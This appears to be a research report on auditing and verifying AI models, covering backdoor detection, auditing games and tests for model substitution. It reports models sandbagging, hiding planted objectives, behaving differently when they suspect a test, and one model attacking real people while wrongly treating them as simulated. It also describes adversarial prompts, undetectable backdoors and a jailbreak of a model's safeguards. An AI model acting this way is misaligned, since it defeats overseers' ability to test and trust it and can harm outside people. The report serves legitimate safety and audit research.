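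*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes what auditors gain from white-box access, which lets them inspect a model's internals. While a model runs, each unit produces a number called an activation, and researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read facts from these numbers. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. If no probe can tell from the activations whether a user is liberal or conservative, the chatbot probably can't adjust its answers to the user's views. But this test would rarely rule out pandering in a capable model, because a model that has processed what the user wrote will usually represent the user's politics whether or not it panders to them.

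The auditor can also calculate gradients, the rates of change that training uses to adjust weights. With the weights held fixed, the auditor can use gradients to find changes to the input that would make a harmful answer more likely. This is harder with text than with images because a token can't change by a small amount, but researchers have found ways around the problem. The resulting prompts are often unintelligible strings that no human tester would think of. Some strings found using open-weight models also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2, so keeping weights private does not fully protect a model from this method.

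Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a model does not show when a tester asks for them, for instance because its developer trained it to refuse.

An auditor who has two versions of a model can subtract one set of weights from the other and study the difference. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) tests this by giving a language model a one-page summary of the change. The weights can show that a narrow rule exists but not whether anyone authorized it, so the verdict also depends on a brief describing what the company asked for. A company may have requested a change that looks like a backdoor, such as a fixed reply to a code word.

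Some backdoors leave clear traces in a model's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scanner that ranks every token in the vocabulary by how likely it is to belong to a trigger, without running the model. Its top candidate was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two models with about 360 million weights each. Eight other models were trained with a penalty that made the trigger harder to find. The trigger still ranked first in some part of each of these models, but other tokens outranked it overall.

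A scanner that finds backdoors may still be unable to show that a model is clean. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports on a scanner that was run on 22 models, five of them backdoored. It labeled four of the backdoored models "backdoored" and the other 18 models "suspicious". Seventeen of those 18 were clean, so the "suspicious" label is mildly reassuring. But the scanner did not label any model clean, so a regulator could not use it to approve one.

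### The undetectable-backdoor theorem

Better scanners may not solve this problem, because some backdoors are provably impossible to find in practice. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside company to train a model to approve or reject loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it.

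A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one. Let D be a test that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. Then for every efficient D, the difference

|Pr[D(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[D(honest model) = 1]|

must be negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the model's size. The definition covers tests that nobody has invented yet.

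Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) can be given a backdoor that is hard to detect from outputs alone. Even an inspector who can query both the original model and the backdoored version has no efficient way to find a single input on which they differ. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption most online security already relies on.

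The result for full inspection is much narrower. An inspector who sees the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training still cannot detect the backdoor, but the proof covers only two simple kinds of model: those built on a technique called random Fourier features, and networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. The proof also needs stronger assumptions. For the random Fourier features models, certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) must be hard to solve. For the single-hidden-layer networks, it must be hard to find a small, tightly connected group of nodes hidden in a large random graph.

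Later work has extended the result, but under conditions that ordinary language models do not meet. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but relies on a form of program scrambling that is far too slow to use. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that even the models without backdoors in the 2024 paper's proof have to contain scrambled programs.

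Bogdanov and colleagues proved that a network with many layers can hide a backdoor that lets its owner find very different inputs the model treats as nearly the same. The proof requires the first layer to consist of fixed random numbers and greatly compress the input, and the later layers to neither exaggerate nor erase differences by much. Under these conditions, the guarantee is stronger than the one from 2022 because it holds even against an inspector with unlimited computing power. If the first layer compresses the input from n numbers to m, the inspector's advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, or about 1 percent with 10,000-fold compression.

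These theorems concern backdoors that somebody plants deliberately, so they do not imply that a model trained in the ordinary way contains one. They also do not imply that every planted backdoor is undetectable, and the scanner that found 14 out of 14 shows that many are not. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains why the 2022 proof for full inspection does not carry over to models that are already trained. The proof compares the backdoored weights with a known random distribution, but nobody can write down the distribution of a trained model's weights. It remains an open question whether somebody could plant a provably undetectable backdoor in an ordinary frontier model, at a reasonable cost and against full inspection.

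The theorems rule out a test that finds every backdoor in every model. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore discuss defenses that do not depend on detection. A verifier could demand proof that training followed an agreed procedure, but would also have to supply or check the random numbers used, because a dishonest trainer could hide a backdoor just by choosing those numbers. Adding random noise to inputs can disable a backdoor if the verifier knows roughly how much the attacker changes them, though an attacker who expects the noise can allow for it. A little further training may not help, since some of these backdoors survive it.

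### Auditing games

Experiments give a better idea of what inspectors can find in practice. In an auditing game, one group trains a model with a hidden flaw, and another tries to find the flaw without knowing what it is. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and then to conceal this objective. Four teams with different levels of access investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of better access from that of the investigators' skill, and nobody can repeat the game with investigators who already know the answer.

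*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that went much worse for the investigators. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, took part. A "red team" prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, meaning that they hid their true abilities. They did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did their best on the tests but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

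A "blue team" of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and probe activations, but they couldn't train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly, fewer than tossing a coin would get on average. They missed one of the sandbaggers and labelled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. The probes detected one sandbagger, but the double negatives also triggered them.

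The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagger. This training sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms because of goals it developed in training.

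To compare tools on a larger scale, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights. They planted 14 behaviors, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in four ways each, teaching the behavior through either example conversations or documents describing it, then using either a milder or a stronger method to train the model not to confess. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

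| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Access to internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Summaries from another auditing agent, Petri | No | 30.9% |
| Forced openings for the model's answers | No | 51.6% |
| Messages the model wrote in the role of the user | No | 53.2% |
| Raw text for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Activations altered to encourage honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

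In the three most successful setups, a helper model wrote many varied inputs. Without the helper model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by nearly four percentage points.

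These results challenge the view that audits need white-box access, but they don't settle the question. Ordinary chat services don't let a customer feed the model raw text or write messages on its behalf, so the best black-box tools need more access than a normal account provides. The agent also made poor use of what it saw. When it investigated a model that cheated on programming tests, a white-box tool pointed directly to the format of such tests, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might have followed the clue.

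Audits work well in easy cases. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The three models had not been trained to hide their sabotage.

### Turning internal activity into text

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model. Lists of activations mean nothing to a human reader, so Anthropic researchers developed a tool that translates them into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool's two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. One part turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation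 from that description alone. Training rewards both parts when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the original.

Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was in a test, although it never said so. The researchers checked these findings by other methods. The tool also made automated auditors better at searching for a planted flaw, which they could find even without the training data.

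A description can be wrong in places and still allow a good reconstruction, because training does not check individual claims. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined a tool of this type for a Qwen model with 7 billion weights and found that the reconstruction depended on as few as 2 percent of the specific claims in the descriptions. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, also found that existing methods can omit or invent details.

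Researchers train a natural language autoencoder for one particular set of weights, but an auditor often receives a fine-tuned copy. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that training a new autoencoder for each copy would cost more than the audit itself. The autoencoder may also restate the text that the model is processing, in which case the auditor would learn nothing new.

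On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that its main goal was no longer a complete explanation of how neural networks work, and that it now prefers research likely to help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A complete explanation had proved difficult, while turning activations into text was going well enough for Anthropic to base working monitors on it. But the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Since the people who build the tools have full access to the weights and still don't rely on them alone, an outside verifier shouldn't either.

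Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Cammarata is less cautious, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most individual neurons (units) in models with up to trillions of weights, though Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. In one type of image model, ordinary improvements in design made 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. Even if the hypothesis is right, a verifier would still have to work out how billions of understandable parts combine to produce a behavior.

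### Tests that the model recognizes

Most evidence about a model's behavior still comes from running it and observing the results. If 10,000 random tests produce no failures, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.03 percent. A service with 100 million requests a day could still have up to 30,000 failures daily at that rate. The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

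That assumption has become harder to defend. In UK AISI's pre-release testing, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). A model can consider this possibility and still act as it otherwise would, so the figure does not show that the results were wrong.

Anthropic examined its models' activations to see whether awareness of being tested affected their choices. In 43 percent of transcripts from automated audits of Mythos 5.2, and 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, the activations linked this awareness to a choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the models behave better or worse, or by how much.

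In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the related model Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. The test took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the findings tentative. But each model's weights were the same with and without the sentence, so a verifier could not have predicted from a matching hash which cheating rate to expect in ordinary use.

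A model can also use its suspicion that it is being tested to excuse bad behavior. In July 2026, during a UK AISI hacking evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behavior is weaker evidence when the model suspects a test.

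Reading a model's written reasoning used to partly explain its behavior, but Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That makes access to activations more valuable, even though the tools for reading them are unreliable.

### The dispute over auditors' access

Developers have mostly let outside auditors query their models but not see inside them. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the practice in January 2024, every publicly known voluntary audit of a leading private model had been limited in this way. They argue that queries can reveal a problem but cannot rule one out, and that a developer who knows the test questions can fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. They also want auditors to see training data, code, documentation and internal test results, so that auditors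 can trace the causes of any problems they find.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes the more modest position that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. It notes that the results reflect how the system would behave in practice, and that black-box access avoids some of the risks of stronger forms of access. AuditBench gives this position some support, since its best tools did not need access to the model's internals.

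The developers' main security concern is that every auditor with a copy of the weights is another target for thieves. They also worry that a competitor could learn from their code, data and methods. Casper and colleagues take both concerns seriously but argue that auditors can do nearly all of this work without taking a copy away. Auditors could test their experiments on a mock model, then have the developer run them on its own servers and return the results. Or they could work in a secure room at the developer's offices, as nuclear inspectors work on site. They would be bound by confidentiality agreements and by conflict-of-interest rules like those for financial auditors.

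Under these arrangements, some experimental results, such as the products of weights and activations, would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. The developer therefore needs a way to object to particular requests, and somebody has to settle the dispute. If the developer runs the servers, the auditor also needs evidence that the experiments used the right weights. Attestation or proofs of inference could provide it.

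The security concern justifies limits on copying the weights, but not a refusal to let auditors fine-tune models or examine activations under supervision. In the sandbagging game, fine-tuning exposed abilities that every other method had missed, and a developer can let auditors fine-tune a model without releasing its weights. Trade secrets are a better reason to limit access to training data and code. Even there, Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly hire from one another.

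### What a verifier can certify now

A verifier who has the weights can certify how many parameters the model has, how many bits each one uses, and which ones differ between two versions. The verifier can also run the model and certify its score on a stated test. If the model produces a working attack on a piece of software, that proves it can produce one, regardless of the prompt or fine-tuning used to elicit it.

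It is harder to show that a model lacks an ability, and the best evidence comes from fine-tuning. If a model still fails at a task after training on good demonstrations of it, the model probably lacked the ability. Such training may also teach the model a new ability, but a regulator can tolerate that error because anyone who stole the weights could train the model the same way. The conclusion covers only the tasks that the verifier tried. When Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbagging models on other tasks, the hidden abilities did not return.

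No method comes close to certifying that a model has no backdoor or hidden goal. In AuditBench, the hardest models to audit had learned their planted behavior from example conversations and had been trained more strongly not to reveal it. Across all the tools, the investigator identified the behavior in these models in only 22.2 percent of runs, even with ten guesses per run.

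## Outside tests of which model a commercial service is running

Most customers have no access to the weights. They send text to a service and have to trust that the model named on the bill produced the reply. The provider has a reason to secretly substitute a smaller model or a quantized copy, because either costs less to run. A regulator that buys the same access as other customers has to rely on the same trust.

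Outsiders can still compare a service's answers with those of a known model. Each model's output has distinctive patterns, such as words it uses unusually often, which show up in a large enough sample. Researchers call such a pattern a fingerprint, though unlike a hash it identifies a model only approximately. The comparison is easiest for open-weight models. Many companies sell access to Meta's Llama models, for example, and an auditor can download the same weights to see how they normally behave.

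### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a statistical test with four steps.

1. The auditor sends a set of prompts to the service, each several times. In the main experiments there were 25 prompts, all fragments of Wikipedia articles for the model to continue, with ten answers to each.
2. The auditor collects the same number of answers from a trusted copy of the model. Both must use the same temperature, a setting that controls how often a service picks less likely tokens.
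3. The auditor measures the distance between the two sets. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token, and the distance is

   (average similarity within the service's set) + (average similarity within the reference set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets).

4. The auditor asks how often chance alone would produce that distance. One way to find out is to mix all the answers together, split them at random into two new sets, and measure again, perhaps 1,000 times.

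Suppose that two answers within each set match at six positions on average, but two answers from different sets match at only five. The distance is 6 + 6 − (2 × 5) = 2. If the same model wrote both sets, the three averages would be about equal and the distance close to zero. If only three of the 1,000 random splits give a distance of 2 or more, chance would produce such a gap about 0.3 percent of the time, and the auditor can conclude that the two sources differ.

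Gao and colleagues first tried the test on changes they had made themselves, such as quantization and watermarking. With the false alarm rate set at 5 percent, the median detection rate across these changes was 77.4 percent. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time, even when they had trained a small Llama model on computer code and tested it on Wikipedia text. An outsider can therefore detect fine-tuning even when testing the model on something unrelated to its purpose.

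In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints, each a single model offered by a single company, covering four Llama models and nine companies. They compared each endpoint with Meta's weights at both full and 16-bit precision and, to be fair to the companies, flagged it only if it differed from both. They flagged 11, and each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and one of them differed from the Llama model it was supposed to be about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo does. Together AI's endpoints all passed. Liang, a co-author, co-founded that company, which the paper discloses. The code is public, so others can repeat the audit.

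A provider may fail a test without committing fraud, for example because it quantized the model to save memory, added a watermark, or made a mistake in the software that picks tokens. Perplexity's answers seemed less varied than the reference answers, which a lower temperature could cause without any change to the weights. But customers were unlikely to know about such choices, since only two of the nine companies had disclosed any technique that would alter the answers.

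### Ways to hide a substitution

To save money, a provider could replace the advertised model with a smaller one from the same family, a quantized copy, a fine-tuned variant, or a model from another family. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) list these substitutions in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, and most of the methods they tried for detecting them failed.

Asking a model what it is does not work well. The models tested could usually name their family and developer, but correctly stated their size or quantization less than 5 percent of the time. When given a hidden instruction to claim to be Llama, other companies' models usually did.

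Exact comparison, by contrast, rejects honest services. Cai and colleagues told several services to always pick the most likely token and sent them 100 prompts. The answers never exactly matched those of a local copy of the model, because nondeterminism and differences in serving software were enough to change the text.

Benchmarks can miss a quantized copy. On MMLU, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 78.2 percent and an 8-bit copy scored 77.8 percent. A classifier trained to recognize models by their writing was right only about half the time when separating an original from its 8-bit copy, although the same kind of classifier had told different models apart with about 98 percent accuracy in earlier research.

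Some services also report the probability that the model gave to each token, which is much better evidence. An auditor with the weights can run the same text through a trusted copy and compare the probabilities. But four of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 reported no probabilities, and a provider that fears an audit can stop reporting them.

A provider can also cheat on only some requests. It could recognize well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model, or it could send a random fraction of requests to a substitute. Cai and colleagues simulated random substitution by mixing answers from an 8-bit copy of a model with answers from the original. When 20 percent of the answers came from the copy, model equality testing flagged the mixture no more often than it would flag an honest service.

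### How many queries an audit needs

A simple example shows why partial substitution is so much harder to detect. Suppose that the advertised model answers a fixed question with "7" 60 percent of the time, and a cheaper substitute does so 40 percent of the time. An auditor asks the question 100 times. The genuine model should give about 60 sevens, with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 4.9.

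The substitute should give about 40. The gap of 20 is about four standard deviations, so with a cutoff of 50 the auditor would be wrong only about 2 percent of the time in either direction.

Now suppose the provider diverts one request in ten. The share of sevens becomes 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58 percent, so the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to two. Random error falls with the square root of the number of queries, so detecting a gap one-tenth as large takes 100 times as many queries. With 10,000 queries, the auditor expects 6,000 sevens from an honest service and 5,800 from the dishonest one. The standard deviation is now 49, so the gap of 200 is again about four standard deviations.

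This assumes that the auditor knows the 60 percent figure exactly. An auditor who has to measure it by querying a reference copy needs about 20,000 queries to the service and another 20,000 to the copy. If the provider diverts only one request in a hundred, even an auditor who knows the figure exactly needs a million queries instead of 10,000.

Questions with one-word answers cost around a hundredth of a cent each, or about $1 for 10,000, so money is rarely the problem. But a test that can detect a shift of two percentage points will also detect legitimate changes of that size. If a software update moves the share of answers that are "seven" from 60 to 58 percent, the auditor sees the same result as if one request in ten had been diverted, and running more queries won't help distinguish the two. Proofs of inference avoid this problem because each one establishes whether a particular answer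 came from the committed weights.

### An audit of unofficial resellers

OpenAI does not offer its API in China, Russia or Iran, but unofficial resellers sell access there. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of them. If a reseller swaps the model, a paper may report results for GPT-5 that came from a different model.

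The team audited three popular resellers between September and December 2025. At each reseller, they tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, for a total of 24 endpoints. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends a service a fixed set of questions, converts the answers into a point in an abstract space, and finds the known model whose answers lie nearest. At 11 endpoints (45.8 percent), the nearest model was not the one advertised. Another three (12.5 percent) matched the advertised model, but their answers lay unusually far from those of the official service.

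To measure LLMmap's error rate, the team built six endpoints, three serving the model they claimed to serve and three serving a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged the genuine ones 3 percent of the time and missed 5 percent of the substitutions. Model equality testing, the team's second check, wrongly flagged 4.7 percent and missed 18.7 percent. At a 3 percent false-alarm rate, 24 genuine endpoints would produce fewer than one mismatch on average, so chance is unlikely to explain the 11 mismatches.

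The individual mismatches are less clear than the total. Only four of the 11 pointed to another company's model. The other seven pointed to a different model from the same developer. In four of those seven, that model was newer or larger than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini, and such a substitution would not normally save a reseller money.

LLMmap matched two endpoints sold as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, an open-weight model with nine billion weights. But the endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and a model that small could hardly score so high. LLMmap can only match an endpoint to models in its database, so the resellers may have been running a more capable model that was not in it. The evidence that something was wrong is stronger than the evidence about which model replaced GPT-5.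 Zhang and colleagues treat a match as support for a substitution, not proof, and say that it doesn't establish the operator's intent.

A correct match can also be misleading. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 83.8 percent at Google to about 37 percent at each reseller. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced how much the model could reason before answering. If so, customers were getting the right weights but a much worse product. The resellers' prices had no detectable relation to the drop in accuracy.

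### Cheaper tests from 2026

Language models often favor particular numbers when asked for a random one. Asked 30 times for a number between 1 and 100, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favored 47 and Llama 3.3 favored 53. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) used these preferences to identify models, putting ten such questions, in four languages, to 165 models at an average cost of 21 cents per model.

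An auditor using this method compares the service's answers with those of a trusted reference and accepts the service if the difference is below a cutoff. Bruckner reports the error rate at the cutoff where the share of genuine models rejected equals the share of impostors accepted. This rate was 7.3 percent with all the questions and 10.6 percent with about 120 queries.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, reduced the test to five multiple-choice questions, each asked 50 times. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, excluding the one-time cost of collecting reference answers. For the four models they examined most closely, the verdict was right more than 99.5 percent of the time, averaged over the genuine model and 15 complete substitutes. They also estimated the share of requests diverted to another model in simulations of partial substitution.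 Quadrupling the number of queries roughly halved the error of that estimate, as expected when error falls with the square root of the number of queries.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, took a different approach and looked for individual answers that the advertised model would hardly ever write. They run each answer through a copy of the model's weights and calculate how surprising it is. The surprise of a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. The score of a whole answer is

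z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

If the model's own answers average a total surprise of 25, with a standard deviation of 5, an answer with a total of 43 scores 3.6. Honest providers may use different temperatures, which make all the answers a little more or less surprising. Mei and colleagues therefore first find the temperature at which the average score is closest to zero, then count the answers that score above 3.

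To set the alarm thresholds, they ran the genuine models under 16 to 19 ordinary configurations and counted the high scores each produced. The thresholds ranged from five to eight high scores among 200 answers. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent on each of the 26 endpoints they classified as ordinary and honest. When a provider diverted 10 percent of requests, the test detected this at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

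The test needs only 200 queries, compared with 10,000 in the example above, because a long answer can contain several words that the advertised model would almost never choose. A single "7", as in that example, could easily have come from either model. But the method works poorly when the substitute closely resembles the original. When the substitute was an older version of one Qwen model, served from the developer's own platform, the test detected it at most 7 percent of the time with long answers, even if the provider diverted a quarter of the requests to it.

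| Test | Queries and cost per audit | False alarms | Detection | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 250 answers; under $1 | 5% | Typically 77% for changes such as quantization | Answers from a trusted copy |
| Bruckner | About 120 one-word answers; at most a few cents | 10.6% | 89.4% for a different model | Answers from a trusted service |
| Miao and colleagues | 250 short answers; 0.3 to 4.8 cents | About 5% | Over 99% for complete substitution, in four models | Answers from a trusted service |
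| Mei and colleagues | 200 answers; under 16 cents, plus 2 to 8 minutes on one chip | At most 6.9% | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, with 10% diverted | The weights |

The detection rates are for different kinds of cheating, so they can't be used to rank the tests. A complete swap for another company's model is much easier to detect than a swap for a quantized copy of the same model.

### Honest services that look dishonest

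All these tests compare behavior, which serving software can change while the weights stay fixed. Some providers, for example, add a penalty that discourages repetition. When Mei and colleagues left such penalties out of their list of ordinary configurations, they wrongly flagged a Qwen model's own developer in 26.9 percent of audits with short answers. They flagged another provider, which openly adds its own instructions to every request, in 79 to 99 percent of audits.

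Miao and colleagues changed the settings of services that were still running the advertised model. A small instruction, such as one to answer in lowercase, made a DeepSeek model fail at least 99 percent of audits. They therefore describe their method as a test of a service's behavior, not its weights.

GPT-4 bought from OpenAI and GPT-4 bought through Microsoft's cloud were 0.39 apart on Bruckner's scale from 0 to 1, even though both sellers were authorized. The typical distance was 0.14 between two samples from the same model and 0.46 between samples from different models. Ten of the 34 pairs of providers selling the same model were further apart than the closest 5 percent of comparisons between different models. Some of those ten results may have been due to substitution, but Bruckner also lists harmless explanations, such as updated weights and authorized quantization.

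Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that long conversations can also cause false alarms, because a model's random choices depend on what came before. In new conversations, Google's Gemma 3 chose 3 as its random digit 94 percent of the time, but after a long conversation it chose 7 in 77 percent of cases. An auditor who compared long conversations with reference answers from new ones would have wrongly flagged the genuine Gemma model every time and a genuine Claude Sonnet 5.5 28 percent of the time.

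A dishonest reseller can also answer the first four turns of a long conversation with the genuine model and the rest with a cheaper one, which saved 52 to 61 percent of the bill in Tian's experiments. The cheaper model imitates the style of the earlier replies, which makes it harder to detect. When Claude Haiku took over from Claude Sonnet, a classifier detected the switch 54 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent when Haiku had written the whole conversation.

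Tian's remedy is to send the same conversation to the official service at about the same time and check whether the reseller's reply stands out from the official ones. Over four turns, with four official replies to each, this caught 81 percent of substitutions and wrongly flagged 5.6 percent of honest sessions. The test cost about 45 cents for Claude Sonnet. In an earlier run, Tian collected the reference replies two to four days after the replies being tested and wrongly flagged three of 24 honest sessions. About one would be expected, so this is weak evidence that reference replies go out of date within days.

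Providers can also try to evade audits. Tian trained a simple classifier that recognized 98 percent of common test questions and mistook 1 percent of real users' requests for tests. A provider with such a classifier could send the questions it flags to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Work from 2026 shows that a provider can also imitate another model's fingerprint.

### What a regulator could learn about a developer

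A regulator investigating a reseller can use the developer's official service as a reference. If the regulator doubts the developer, it needs a different reference, but there may be none for a closed-weight model because the developer may hold the only copies of the weights. The 2026 paper *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* proposes a test that needs no reference, but the test is for how much reasoning effort a service applies rather than which model it runs.

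The regulator can still compare the service with itself at an earlier date, as Gao and colleagues point out. It could collect answers on the day it finishes its safety tests and repeat the questions every week. A clear change in the answers would mean that the service no longer behaves as it did when tested. The cause might be new weights, new instructions or a software update, so the change would be a reason to question the developer but would not prove a violation. This test would be more useful if the law required developers to announce such updates, because the regulator could then concentrate on unannounced ones.

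A more serious worry is that a developer gives known testers a better-behaved model. To check for this, the regulator could buy ordinary accounts in several countries, send the same questions through them and its official test account, and compare the answers. It wouldn't need a trusted reference, since it would only be checking whether the accounts get the same service. The questions would have to look like ordinary requests. A difference in the answers would still not prove that the weights differ, because a developer can sell products that share weights but have different safeguards.

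Public models also provide a reference that no developer controls. The company Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own proprietary model. Bruckner measured a distance of only 0.141 between it and an open-weight Qwen model, about the typical distance between two samples from one model. Bruckner does not accuse Writer of anything, but a regulator could reasonably ask how the company made the model. The lack of a match is much weaker evidence of a model's origin. NVIDIA built one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, but after heavy further training its answers were closer to Qwen's than to any Llama model's.

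The strongest arrangement would need the developer's help at the start. The developer would run the declared weights on an attested server, where the regulator could collect reference answers to compare later with answers from the public service. The regulator would need access to that server again after each software update, and at that point it might do better to require attestation for the public service as well. Without reference answers from an attested server, a developer that declared one set of weights and served another from the first day would pass every comparison with its own earlier answers.

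## The 2026 US order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted organizations in Project Glasswing, its program for securing important software. Fable 5 "has the same underlying model weights as Mythos 5", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), but comes with additional safeguards. Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model. The order, which arose from a dispute about the safeguards, lasted 18 days.

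### One set of weights, two products

Most of the difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 comes from classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests and replies. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, when a classifier flags a request related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the service tells the user. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. In the rest, Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5. On hacking tests, Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 scored far higher at developing attacks. Anthropic said in a footnote that it gave the products different names because of the safeguards. It also planned to offer some researchers a version with the cybersecurity classifiers but without the biology and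 chemistry ones.

If an inspector had hashed the weights on a Fable 5 server and a Mythos 5 server, the hashes would have been identical, provided Anthropic stored both copies in the same format. Yet if a user asked for a working attack on a piece of software, one service would develop it and the other would pass the request to a weaker model.

The evidence that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same weights is Anthropic's own statement. It is believable because Anthropic had little to gain from making it, and in doing so told attackers that they could reach Mythos 5's abilities by getting past Fable 5's safeguards.

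### The order and its withdrawal

On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its own researchers, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

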